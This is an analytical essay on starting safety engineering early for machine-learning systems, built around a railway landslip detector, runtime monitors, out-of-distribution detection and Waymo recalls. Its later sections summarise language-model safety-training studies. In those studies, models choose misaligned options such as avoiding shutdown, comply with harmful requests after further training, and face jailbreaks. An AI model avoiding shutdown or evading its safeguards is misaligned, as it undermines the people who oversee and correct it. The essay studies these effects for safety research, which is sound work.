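Early work may also help explain the flat curve. The teams in the sample reviewed their own and each other's work as they went and removed 44% of defects before coding. Menzies and colleagues also cite a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, on which the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to a development process that dealt with architectural risks first. If he was right, late fixes were cheap on that project because the developers had made the hard decisions well at the start. We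 cannot tell from the study whether the same is true of the 171 projects, because it had no comparison group that skipped the early reviews.

### Higher costs and weaker protection

Many writers on safety claim that late fixes both cost more and protect people less. Leveson calls protective equipment added to a finished design "usually more expensive and less effective". A US Naval Safety Center web page, *System Safety Approach to Acquisition Risk and Cost Management*, lists greater danger to people, expensive retrofits and missed schedules as results of finding hazards late, but gives no supporting data.

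The difference matters because it determines who bears the burden of a late start. If late fixes only cost more, a rich developer can pay for them, and the public is just as safe once they are in place, but if late fixes are weaker, the people near the machine bear the extra risk.

The military evidence on cost is thin. Jones quotes a 1986 estimate by the Naval Safety Center that an effective safety programme saves at least four times what it costs, usually by avoiding engineering changes at a million dollars or more each. The Center was asking for funds at the time. Frola and Miller compared a typical safety programme, at $5 million to $10 million over ten years, with the loss of one F-18 fighter at $25 million. At $10 million, the programme would break even if it had a 40% chance of saving one aircraft. This is a good argument for having a safety programme, but it applies equally to one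 that starts late and still saves an aircraft.

Late fixes to hardware, and to products that customers already have, probably do cost more, because somebody has to recall, rebuild and retest them. But the evidence here doesn't show that costs rise by a fixed multiple, and for small software projects they may rise only slightly before delivery. The claim that early safety work brings a hundredfold saving is based on a few large projects from the 1970s and on reports that nobody can check.

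In *Advantages of Early System Safety Influence*, Hewitt and Foito (2018) conclude from case studies of helicopters and other rotorcraft that earlier safety analysis can substantially reduce the delays and extra costs that design changes cause. They also argue that it lets engineers take corrective action at a higher level in the order of precedence, which makes the action more effective and leaves less risk. They present the cases as a demonstration of the savings, but they describe the reduction in risk as "expected". Their stated aim is to encourage earlier analysis, so the cases show what can happen but not how often.

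The chemical accidents provide some evidence against the claim that late fixes are weaker. About 59% of the design changes that Kidam and Hurme found in accident reports involved the equipment or the process itself, such as a different construction material or a safer heat-transfer fluid. The other 41% involved things like settings, manuals and emergency plans. Investigators evidently thought strong controls were still possible in plants already running. But these changes were recommendations made after an accident, when managers are probably more willing to pay for a rebuild than after an engineer's warning.

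Records of repair time can also hide weaker fixes. Suppose a team finds a hazard during final testing and adds a warning message in twenty minutes because a redesign would take a month. A log of repair times would then show a quick late fix. Menzies and colleagues measured how long each fix took, not how well it worked, so their results are compatible with late fixes being weaker.

So far, the claim that late fixes are weaker rests on a convincing mechanism and a handful of cases, but researchers could test it directly. The Department of Defense requires its projects to keep a tracking system that records every identified hazard, the measures chosen to control it, and the risk before and after those measures. Researchers could use these records to compare hazards of similar severity and see whether those found later received controls lower in the order of precedence.

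Premise 1 is therefore sound for choices on which much of a design depends, such as a robot's gears or a ship's basic structure. It is much weaker for software that a small team can rewrite in an afternoon. A learned component is also software, so developers can replace it without changing the robot's gears, but its behaviour is harder to correct the more their data and training have already fixed it.

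## How data and training set a system's behaviour

If the track robot's emergency brake comes on too late, a programmer can find the line of code that sets the distance and change it. No such line exists for a landslip detector that misses wet clay, because the miss comes from parameters set in training. The usual remedy is to retrain the model with more images. According to premise 2, data and training are among the early choices that limit later controls. How much they limit those controls depends on how easily testing reveals a bad choice and retraining corrects it.

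### Training data as a specification

Engineers check the code of an ordinary software component against a written specification. For a learned component, the National Academies explain, a set of training examples takes the place of the specification. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) likewise describes data as encoding developers' requirements for a model. For example, developers supply thousands of labelled images of landslips instead of writing down that a landslip is soil or rock that has slid onto the track. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Marc Zeller of Siemens calls this "specification by example" and lists it among the reasons such systems are hard to assure.

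A specification of this kind is always incomplete. Even for a small greyscale image, 256 pixels square with 256 possible shades per pixel, the number of possible images has nearly 158,000 digits. Most of them would be meaningless noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to collect. Developers therefore rely on interpolation. If the model is right about a landslip at noon and at dusk, they expect it to be right about the same landslip in the late afternoon. The National Academies point out that safety depends on this assumption and that some algorithms have difficulty meeting it.

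Gaps in a written specification are easier to spot than gaps in training data. A reader can notice that a ten-page document never mentions snow, but someone scrolling through 200,000 images probably won't notice that none of them shows snow unless they are looking for it. Engineers can also read ordinary code and work out what it will do with an untested input, which they mostly cannot do with the parameters of a large neural network.

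Ashmore and colleagues add that the data should cover failures and attacks as well as normal operation. Normal operation includes a fly on the camera lens. A cracked lens is a failure elsewhere in the system that changes the model's input, and an attacker may craft inputs to deceive the model. Their 2019 list of open problems included measuring how completely a data set covers normal operation. Six years later, the National Academies still found that a learned component's validity depends on the training data varying in every important way, and that nobody can check this before deployment.

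### Choices that create hazards before training

Developers make many of the choices that matter for safety before there is a model to inspect, such as which operating conditions to list. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a data set of German road signs, which would be the wrong data for a car meant for British roads. If the track robot's developers left standing water off their list, the detector could mistake a flooded track for a clear one. If the testers work from the same list, their images won't show standing water either, so the detector's good score will be accurate only for the conditions on the list.

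Listing a condition isn't enough if developers tune the system in a different one. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied LiDAR car detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They set a threshold for rejecting uncertain detections. An average of 9% of the detections that passed were wrong in clear weather, compared with 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty scores separate right detections from wrong ones did not get worse in rain, so a team relying on it would have missed the problem. The rainy recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

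The choice of sensors limits what a system can learn, however much data it is trained on. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyses a design for driverless freight trains with two detection channels, so that one can detect obstacles the other misses. But both channels use camera images, so fog, snow or a sandstorm can spoil the images for both at once. The paper treats this shared failure as unavoidable but detectable. Poor visibility can also distort a test. If people label the test images by eye, they cannot mark an obstacle hidden by fog, so nobody will count the model's failure to find it as an error.

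Developers also choose the classes, which are the categories the model can output. If these are "landslip", "vegetation" and "clear", the model has to put a dead sheep into one of them, and "clear" would be dangerous. A separate detector for unfamiliar objects helps only partly. As the National Academies explain, networks tend to learn just the features they need to tell the known classes apart, so the detector may miss a new object that differs in some other way. Test data usually have the same classes, so they may contain no correct label for the sheep. Patel and Jung met a milder form of this problem with KITTI, another public driving data set. They excluded 2,454 detections, about 8% of the total, because these fell on vans or in unannotated parts of the image and so could not safely be counted as wrong.

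Labelling rules decide which examples belong to which class. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The answer matters if a car's software expects cyclists to move faster and give way differently. Without a rule, labellers will disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier labels. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average 81% consistent. The figure may not hold for street scenes, but the difficulty does. If the test labels follow the same bad rule as the training labels, a model that repeats the labellers' mistake is scored as correct. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues that labelling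 needs its own written requirements, separate from other data requirements, and offers a scenario-based template.

Sampling determines how many examples of each kind the data contain. Ashmore and colleagues note that a data set built from volunteers may consist mostly of people between 20 and 40, even if the system has to work for all ages. Sampling can also create accidental patterns. The National Academies mention a model for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If most of the robot's landslip images came from one cutting with a concrete wall, the detector might likewise learn to look for the wall. A test sample drawn the same way would contain the same wall, so the shortcut would still produce correct answers. Testers can expose such shortcuts by changing the backgrounds of images, but they need to suspect one first.

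A model can meet its training objective while failing on rare cases, as with the detector that scores 99% by never reporting a landslip. If wet clay across the rails appears in one frame in 10,000, a model that gets all of those frames wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A team that reports only an average score will not see the loss. The National Academies recommend setting a separate error target for each scenario.

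Finally, developers decide how to divide the data between training and testing. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a random division puts near-copies of the training images into the test. According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800, an international document on AI safety in road vehicles, lists this as a lack of independence. Even dividing the data by journey may not be enough. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined models that use a car's sensors to map lane lines, road edges and crossings. In the nuScenes dataset, about 80% of the samples held back for evaluation lay within 5 m of a training sample, because the cars had driven the same streets repeatedly. A model could therefore score well by memorising streets instead of mapping them from the sensor data. When the researchers separated the training and test areas, some methods lost more than 45 points on a 100-point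 accuracy scale. A developer who relied on the original scores could have deployed cars on unfamiliar streets with too much confidence in their mapping.

A tester who suspects one of these gaps can usually design a test for it. Conventional software has the same weakness to some extent, because its tests also tend to follow its specification. But with a learned component, there is much less to examine besides the tests.

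### Entanglement

Suppose a tester correctly suspects that the detector misses wet clay. The team collects 500 images of wet clay and retrains the model. Retraining changes parameters that also affect how the model responds to ballast, vegetation and people, so those responses may change too. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* calls this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Adding or removing one input can change how a model uses all the others. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists entanglement among the problems of AI systems, but attributes it to poor separation between parts of the code. That suggests developers can avoid some of it, for instance by keeping the emergency brake out of the landslip model. They are much less able to separate behaviours within one network.

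Researchers measure one effect of entanglement by counting "negative flips", test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the same image-recognition network, trained on the same data from different random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of images while the overall score stayed the same.

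In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, then trained a new one from scratch on all 1,000. The error rate on the original categories rose only from 25.6% to 28.4%, but 9.2% of the test images in those categories went from right to wrong (negative flips). Images that went from wrong to right offset most of these in the error rate. The best method they tried for preventing negative flips still left 6.0%, or 3.5% when the new network was also larger. Adding 500 categories is a far bigger change than correcting one kind of landslip, and training from scratch causes more flips than other ways of updating a model, so a small repair would probably cause fewer negative flips.

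Methods designed for small repairs have side effects as well. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of them on five sets of images. Some methods retrain the whole model on extra or selected data, while others adjust only particular layers or neurons. The narrowest methods, which adjusted neurons, lowered overall accuracy by an average of 1%, whereas those that retrained the whole model raised it by 0.17%. No method gave the best repair while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and the model's earlier correct answers. The methods also worked less well on larger models. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) adds that retraining does not always fix even the defect it is meant to correct.

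After a repair for wet clay, the team needs to repeat its tests for vegetation, snow, people and everything else. Much of this takes little effort because a computer can run stored images through the new model overnight, but trials on real track take longer. Test images that engineers used to guide the repair are no longer an independent check on it.

In these experiments, retraining did not reliably remove unwanted behaviour, which supports premise 2, at least for image classifiers. But the experiments count all flips equally, even though mistaking a landslip for clear track could derail a train and mistaking one breed of dog for another is harmless. They therefore don't show how much the side effects matter for safety.

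### The number of test cases for a rare hazard

Rare hazards make both the original testing and the retesting much harder. If a model's true error rate is p, it will get through n independent test cases without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a team wants to support the claim that its detector misses fewer than 0.1% of wet-clay landslips, with 95% confidence. It needs enough cases that a detector with a true error rate of 0.1% or worse would pass no more than one time in twenty:

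0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Dividing three by the error rate gives a quick approximation of 3,000. If wet clay appears in one frame in 10,000, a team that collects frames at random needs about 30 million to get 2,995 that show it.

At ten frames a second, a robot would record that many in about 830 hours, but frames of the same landslip aren't independent cases. A robot approaching a landslip from 30 m away at full speed takes seven seconds to reach it and records about 70 frames of the same mud. If the detector gets the first frame right, it will probably get most of the others right too. The team therefore needs 2,995 different landslips. With the invented figures used earlier (200 patrols a year per robot, one in a hundred of which meets a landslip), a fleet of forty robots would meet 80 a year and need more than 37 years, even if every landslip were wet clay.

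Patel and Jung show with real data how much it matters to count independent recordings rather than frames. They had thousands of frames but far fewer separate recordings. To show that no more than 1% of accepted detections were wrong, their method would have needed at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The test portion of nuScenes had 67, about ten of them in rain, and KITTI's had about 20, so neither data set had enough recordings to support even the 1% limit.

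We can estimate the value of naming the hazard early if we make two more assumptions. Suppose a team looks for wet clay by visiting known landslip sites, searching railway archives and staging some slips, and finds it in one frame in ten, with each of those frames showing a different slip. Suppose also that the main data collection produces two million frames.

A team that identifies the hazard before collecting data needs about 30,000 frames to test for it, instead of 30 million, plus more for training. It can write the labelling rule once, reserve the test cases from the start, and choose another sensor if wet clay and shadow look too alike on camera. If it identifies the hazard only afterwards, its two million frames will include about 200 of wet clay, which may be labelled as clear track. The team then has to find and relabel those frames, collect the missing cases, retrain the model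 and repeat the other tests. If it needs real landslips, it may have to wait for the next wet season.

However, the second team can also search for wet clay deliberately, so it too needs about 30,000 new frames rather than 30 million. The thousandfold reduction comes from knowing what to look for, even if the team finds out late. But a team that finds out late has to repeat work, falls behind schedule, and loses options such as using a different sensor. A team that never identifies the hazard is worst off. It could collect 30 million frames and still learn nothing about wet clay, because nobody would count those frames separately.

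The figure of 2,995 also assumes that the test cases resemble the landslips the robot will meet, which staged mud may not, and that the detector makes no errors. With one error, the team would need about 4,740 cases. A detector with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore calculates how many cases are needed to give a good enough system at least an 80% chance of passing. This requires larger samples unless the system is far better than the limit.

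The calculation also treats every case as either right or wrong. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) argues that this makes little sense for trains, because a train detects an obstacle gradually as it approaches. The useful measure is the distance at which the system has detected a given share of obstacles. A robot that notices a landslip from 2 m away has detected it, but too late to stop. The team can deal with this by counting only detections made from farther away than a set distance, but someone has to set that distance before the test begins.

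### Requirements for learned components

A common objection is that nobody can write such requirements early. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write rules for recognising a landslip or a pedestrian, so on this view a safety engineer who joined at the concept stage would have nothing definite to ask for.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins, who surveyed the research on this problem, agree that specifying everything a learned component should do may be impractical, and that "pedestrian" has no definition precise enough to test software against. But they conclude that partial specification is viable. They also warn that skipping specification altogether can lead to higher costs and complications, citing earlier work with one example from cars and one from health care.

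A partial specification defines what the component has to achieve for the whole system to be safe, but not how to recognise anything. For the landslip detector, a performance requirement could be to report 99.9% of landslips that cover a rail before the robot comes within 10 m of them. A robustness requirement could extend this to heavy rain, dusk and a dirty lens. Data requirements could follow Ashmore and colleagues, who propose that data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The test data might have to include 3,000 separate landslips, with a minimum number for each type of soil. Engineers can write these requirements before anyone trains a model, although they may have to revise the numbers.

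*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies a similar approach to a simple automatic braking system, in which a learned component detects pedestrians and ordinary code controls the brakes. The safety requirements are explicit, and engineers can test them in a simulator. The example is deliberately small, so it shows that the approach can work but not that it would work for a complete self-driving car.

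Numerical requirements are hard to set at the start of a project, because nobody yet knows how many images a detector will need to reach 99.9% accuracy, or whether it can reach that level at all. The National Academies suggest collecting a small sample, training on it, and plotting how accuracy improves as the amount of data grows. Developers can then estimate how much more data they need, and decide whether to pay for it or to handle more errors elsewhere in the system. Some requirements therefore have to wait until after the first experiments, but they can still shape the main data collection, which takes a lot of work to redo.

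Shahbeigi and Hawkins also found serious gaps in the methods. Researchers have no agreed definition of robustness and few practical ways to trace a requirement for the whole vehicle down to one for its training data, and retraining makes that connection harder to maintain. High recall does not guarantee safety, because missing a speed-limit sign matters more on a busy road than on an empty one. Even AMLAS, a process for assuring learned components that Hawkins helped to develop, gives too little detail on how to write the requirements. The survey mostly covers proposals, few of which industry has widely adopted, and it offers little evidence that projects with early requirements produced safer systems. Shahbeigi and Hawkins expect monitoring in operation to compensate for incomplete specifications, so their answer to the objection depends partly on how well a monitor can catch the mistakes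 of a model that is already trained.

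## What protection can be added after training

Premise 3 is that protection added later does not fully make up for early choices. It would be false if a monitor could reliably catch a finished model's mistakes, because developers could then train first and think about safety afterwards. Some of the best evidence against the premise comes from the F-16, a fighter aircraft that had been in service for more than thirty years when the U.S. Air Force added a new form of protection.

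### An automatic pull-up for the F-16

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, for example when disoriented. Such crashes account for 75% of deaths in F-16s, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. In September 2014 the Air Force began adding Auto GCAS, a software update, to existing F-16s. As Doby explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (2014), the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up.

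Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the update saved two pilots within four months, but that two others died in such crashes in late 2014, when the Air Force had just begun the work. The Air Force Research Laboratory now credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes.

Auto GCAS does not depend on the pilot's judgement, which has already failed when the system is needed. It needs an accurate position, a map, flight controls that a computer can operate, and a safe direction to fly, which near the ground is up. Most of the aircraft could provide all this, but some older F-16s have analog flight computers. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, these need additional digital cards to run the software.

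Auto GCAS protects against the errors of a human pilot. Engineers use much the same arrangement to protect against the errors of learned software.

### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system in operation and intervenes when the system crosses a limit. Engineers often combine it with a fallback controller in a design called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee to be safe, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. On the track robot, the design could work like this:

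1. The learned software chooses a speed.
2. The monitor reads the actual speed, and the LiDAR's distance to the nearest object on the track.
3. It calculates how far the robot would travel before it stopped.
4. If that distance, plus a margin, exceeds the distance to the object, the monitor disconnects the learned software and the safe controller applies the brakes.

The monitor doesn't need to recognise the object, so engineers can write and check it as ordinary code, even after they have trained the model. But it is limited by the robot's sensors and brakes. Suppose the brakes take one second to respond and then slow the robot at 1 m/s² on level track. At v metres per second, the robot needs v + v²/2 metres to stop. That is about 13 m at its top speed of 15 km/h, well within the LiDAR's 30 m range. If the operator later wants to run the robot at 30 km/h, it will need 43 m, and no monitor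 could stop it in time for an object detected at 30 m. The operator would have to keep the lower speed or pay for better brakes or sensors.

Monitors also make assurance easier. Aviation grades the rigour of software development from level A, the most demanding, to level E. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) explain that engineers can develop a monitor and its fallback to level A and leave a complex conventional function at level C. They find compelling evidence that monitors work well in aviation. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit what a learned controller may do, without having to verify the controller itself.

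Fenn and colleagues doubt, however, that engineers can meet two of this arrangement's requirements when the function is learned. The function itself would have to reach level C, and the monitor would have to detect every way the function can fail, under all operating conditions.

The second condition is especially hard to meet when the mistake is in perception. A monitor for the landslip detector would have to determine whether the brown shape ahead is a landslip, which is the problem that required machine learning in the first place. If the monitor relies on the detector's own output, it inherits the detector's errors. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method for cars that enlarges the box a model draws around each object. Its designers proved mathematically that the enlarged box contains the whole object if the original box overlapped it. The method cannot help when the model misses a pedestrian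 completely, because there is no box to enlarge.

A monitor with its own sensors avoids this problem, but some researchers object that the main system will always have better perception than its monitor, and conclude that the two should share their inputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. For example, a monitor that cannot tell a plastic bag from a rock has to brake for both. The paper proposes letting monitors use the learned component's output, which such designs normally prohibit, and derives conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. Engineers would have to show that a given system meets those conditions.

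The fallback also needs a safe state to reach, and a car in traffic often can't safely stop where it is. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. Driving to the kerb would be better, but a car can only do that if enough of its sensing and steering still works. Fenn and colleagues note that designers must decide whether the fallback should match the main function or merely "limp home", which depends partly on how often the fallback will take over. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for Britain's defence research laboratory, treat recovery as a separate part of the argument. Their monitor has guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, but even guards that work perfectly are of little use without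 a safe action to trigger.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs, such as camera images, that are unlike anything in the training data. A monitor that checks distances cannot do this. Developers choose a score for how much an input differs from the training data, and set a threshold. In operation, the system scores each input and responds if the score exceeds the threshold, for example by slowing down or asking a person.

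*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review, uses a traffic-sign detector to show where unfamiliar inputs come from. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the data covered, because of how the developers set up the training. A detector that compares inputs with the training data will find this last gap particularly difficult to catch, because the sign will resemble the training data. Fenn and colleagues agree that monitors for surprises among apparently ordinary inputs are hard to specify and build.

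Unfamiliar inputs can also come from the machine itself. The review gives the examples of a camera that produces blurred images and a worn sensor mounting that has begun to vibrate. A detector added late could be very useful in such cases, because it may notice a fault that nobody listed when designing the system.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose the track robot's detector raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary frames. A two-hour patrol at ten frames a second produces 72,000 frames and therefore 720 false alarms, an average of one every ten seconds. The engineers could make the robot wait for ten suspicious frames in a row, but at full speed it travels about 4 m in that time. They could instead raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more of the unfamiliar objects.

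It is also hard to measure how many unfamiliar objects a detector misses. The National Academies note that once developers have examples of a new object, they will usually want to train the model on them, and then the object is no longer new. Testers can hold some examples back, but the resulting estimate is valid only if future unfamiliar objects resemble the ones held back. Many of these detectors are themselves learned components, so they also need training data and assurance.

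The response to an alarm also depends on the original design. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead could slow down and move closer for a better view, or turn up its headlights at night. Engineers can add such responses late only if the sensors have enough range and the planning software can handle an object of unknown type. The 2025 review likewise recommends that developers decide before deployment what should happen after an alarm, both immediately and in later updates. It identifies useful techniques at every stage of development, but a survey of techniques cannot show how many accidents they prevent.

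### Narrowing the operating conditions

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and stop using it where it performs badly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road, and the water swept it away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles to change their software. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that on faster roads the software could slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo tightened its limits on operating in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a full remedy, which it had not finished by mid-May.

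The regulator said the perception software could recognise the hazard, IBTimes UK reports, but the car was still able to continue into the water. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might therefore have made no difference. Keeping cars away from areas prone to flash floods works whether the mistake lies in perception or in planning, and Waymo could do it within days.

A limit like this only works if someone can tell when it applies without relying on the faulty component. Weather forecasts and flood maps make that possible for heavy rain. Temporary hazards are harder to identify this way because they can appear anywhere on an otherwise suitable road. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes another 2026 recall, in which cars had driven past ramp closure signs. An operator could avoid that hazard by using an up-to-date list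 of closures or keeping its cars off freeways, but the list may be incomplete, and a freeway ban would affect far more trips than necessary.

Narrower limits also make the system less useful. When Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio, passengers presumably travelled in other ways that may not have been safer. By Waymo's own figures, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. A cautious car can also obstruct traffic. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that in early May one blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

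### Further training, early and late

The remaining option is to correct the behaviour itself, by retraining the model or changing the code around it. Waymo tried to correct its software after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. It said that all the affected cars had the new software by 17 November 2025. A year later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, as Chen reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This does not prove that the fix failed, since the cars may have driven more miles and witnesses may have become more likely to report incidents. Waymo had reported no collisions when it filed the recall.

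Researchers can test how the timing of safety work affects small language models by training the same model several times and changing only when it receives safety data. We can't rerun Waymo's history this way to see what would have happened had it dealt with school buses from the start. Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). In post-training, developers teach it to answer requests and refuse harmful ones.

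*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text. For the other, the researchers rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers, added refusals and moral lessons, and marked harmful text with a warning tag. Both models then had nearly identical post-training, including practice at refusing, and complied with almost no harmful requests. After both were trained further on school mathematics problems, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 8.4%.

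Part of this difference came from a filter that runs while the model writes. At each step, it discards the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the warning tag. The filter is a kind of runtime monitor, but it depends on what the model has learned about the tag. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in post-training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. When the tag was in pretraining, it complied with about 8%. The rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons alone had reduced compliance to 20.0%.

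This is evidence for premise 3, but the early group also received far more safety material, so the amount may explain some of the gap. Choosing data more cautiously did not always help. A model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, more than the ordinary model, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise them.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tested different starting points. The models, again with 1.7 billion parameters, began to receive the safety material at the start of pretraining, or after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. Until then they saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often produced the safest models, but with the filter, starting at the beginning was usually best. Even the latest start came long before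 post-training, and choosing safe text for the first 60% is itself an early safety measure.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against premise 3. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on dilemmas with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Adding stories and articles about AI systems that behave well, about 1% of the training text, reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% before post-training. Other models saw such documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training. After post-training, these models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that had seen such documents throughout, with a tenth as much added text.

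In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of timing from the effect of quantity more carefully. They added short comments, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another was trained on the same comments only near the end, and both had identical post-training. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the early model chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late model. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. The late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

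These results conflict on whether starting late is good enough for dilemmas. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues wrote documents about situations like those in many of their test questions, while Minder and colleagues used dilemmas that their training had never targeted. Late training may work well for situations developers can describe and less well for those they haven't thought of. But both teams used small models and fixed answer choices, and Minder and colleagues found that early training's advantage on the dilemmas depended on post-training in a matching style.

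Minder and colleagues also tested how well safety training survived later training on chemistry. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to 20–60%, even against models with early safety training. Mixing in one of the earlier safety examples for every twenty chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. This late remedy is effective and needs few extra examples, but the developer must control the later training. Anyone who downloads a model and trains it further can leave those examples out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines that situation and finds that removing dangerous material from the pretraining data protects against deliberate retraining, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, better than safeguards added afterwards. This is probably because the model never learned the material, so it has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover.

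It is still unsettled whether safety data added between pretraining and post-training has lasting effects. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) proposes transferring safety from a safety-pretrained model to larger, more capable existing models. If this works well, developers could add much of the benefit of early safety training after a model has been trained, which would weaken premise 3 for language models.

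### How far the language-model results apply to vehicles and medical devices

None of these experiments involved a vehicle or a medical device, and their percentages do not carry over to such systems. A language model that gives dangerous instructions after mathematics training already had the relevant knowledge, and post-training had only trained it not to use that knowledge. A landslip detector that misses wet clay lacks the knowledge it needs. It needs better images, and it may learn from them as well in its second year as in its first. People also do not usually try to manipulate a detector into making mistakes.

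One result probably applies more widely. Maini and colleagues' two models looked equally safe until training on an unrelated subject revealed the difference. A medical-imaging team that retrains its model for a new scanner should therefore repeat its old safety tests, even if the retraining was unrelated to them. The experiments apply more directly to a car or medical device that uses a language model to interpret instructions, although such a system would still need testing for physical hazards.

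### Which hazards late protection can control

A monitor added late can control a hazard well if a simple sensor can measure the hazard, there is enough time to respond, and the system has a safe state to reach. Ground collisions in the F-16 meet all three conditions, and so does a person in front of a slow robot on a closed line. For such hazards, premise 3 is close to false. A monitor ranks below removing the hazard in the order of precedence, but the F-16's monitor has saved 12 pilots, which is a good argument for adding one late.

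Operators can often also control hazards that depend on outside conditions, such as floods or fog, if they can identify those conditions independently and accept the loss of service. Further training can correct a known mistake if developers have suitable data and repeat the other tests. The language-model experiments suggest that further training is less dependable when developers want good behaviour in situations nobody has described.

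Protection added after training is weakest when the hazard is a perception error that no independent sensor can catch, or when every available action can cause harm. The landslip detector has the first problem. If it wrongly reports a clear line with high confidence, the distance monitor will not intervene, and wet clay may look ordinary enough to pass the test for unfamiliar inputs.

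## How safety engineers take part from the concept stage

The best time to prevent a detector from mistaking wet clay for ordinary ballast is before anyone has chosen its cameras or labels. The project may then be only a few pages describing what the robot is for, where it will run and who will use it. There is not yet a design or model to test, so safety engineers who join at this stage compare ways of inspecting the line, look for hazards in the description, write the first safety requirements and plan the evidence for the safety case.

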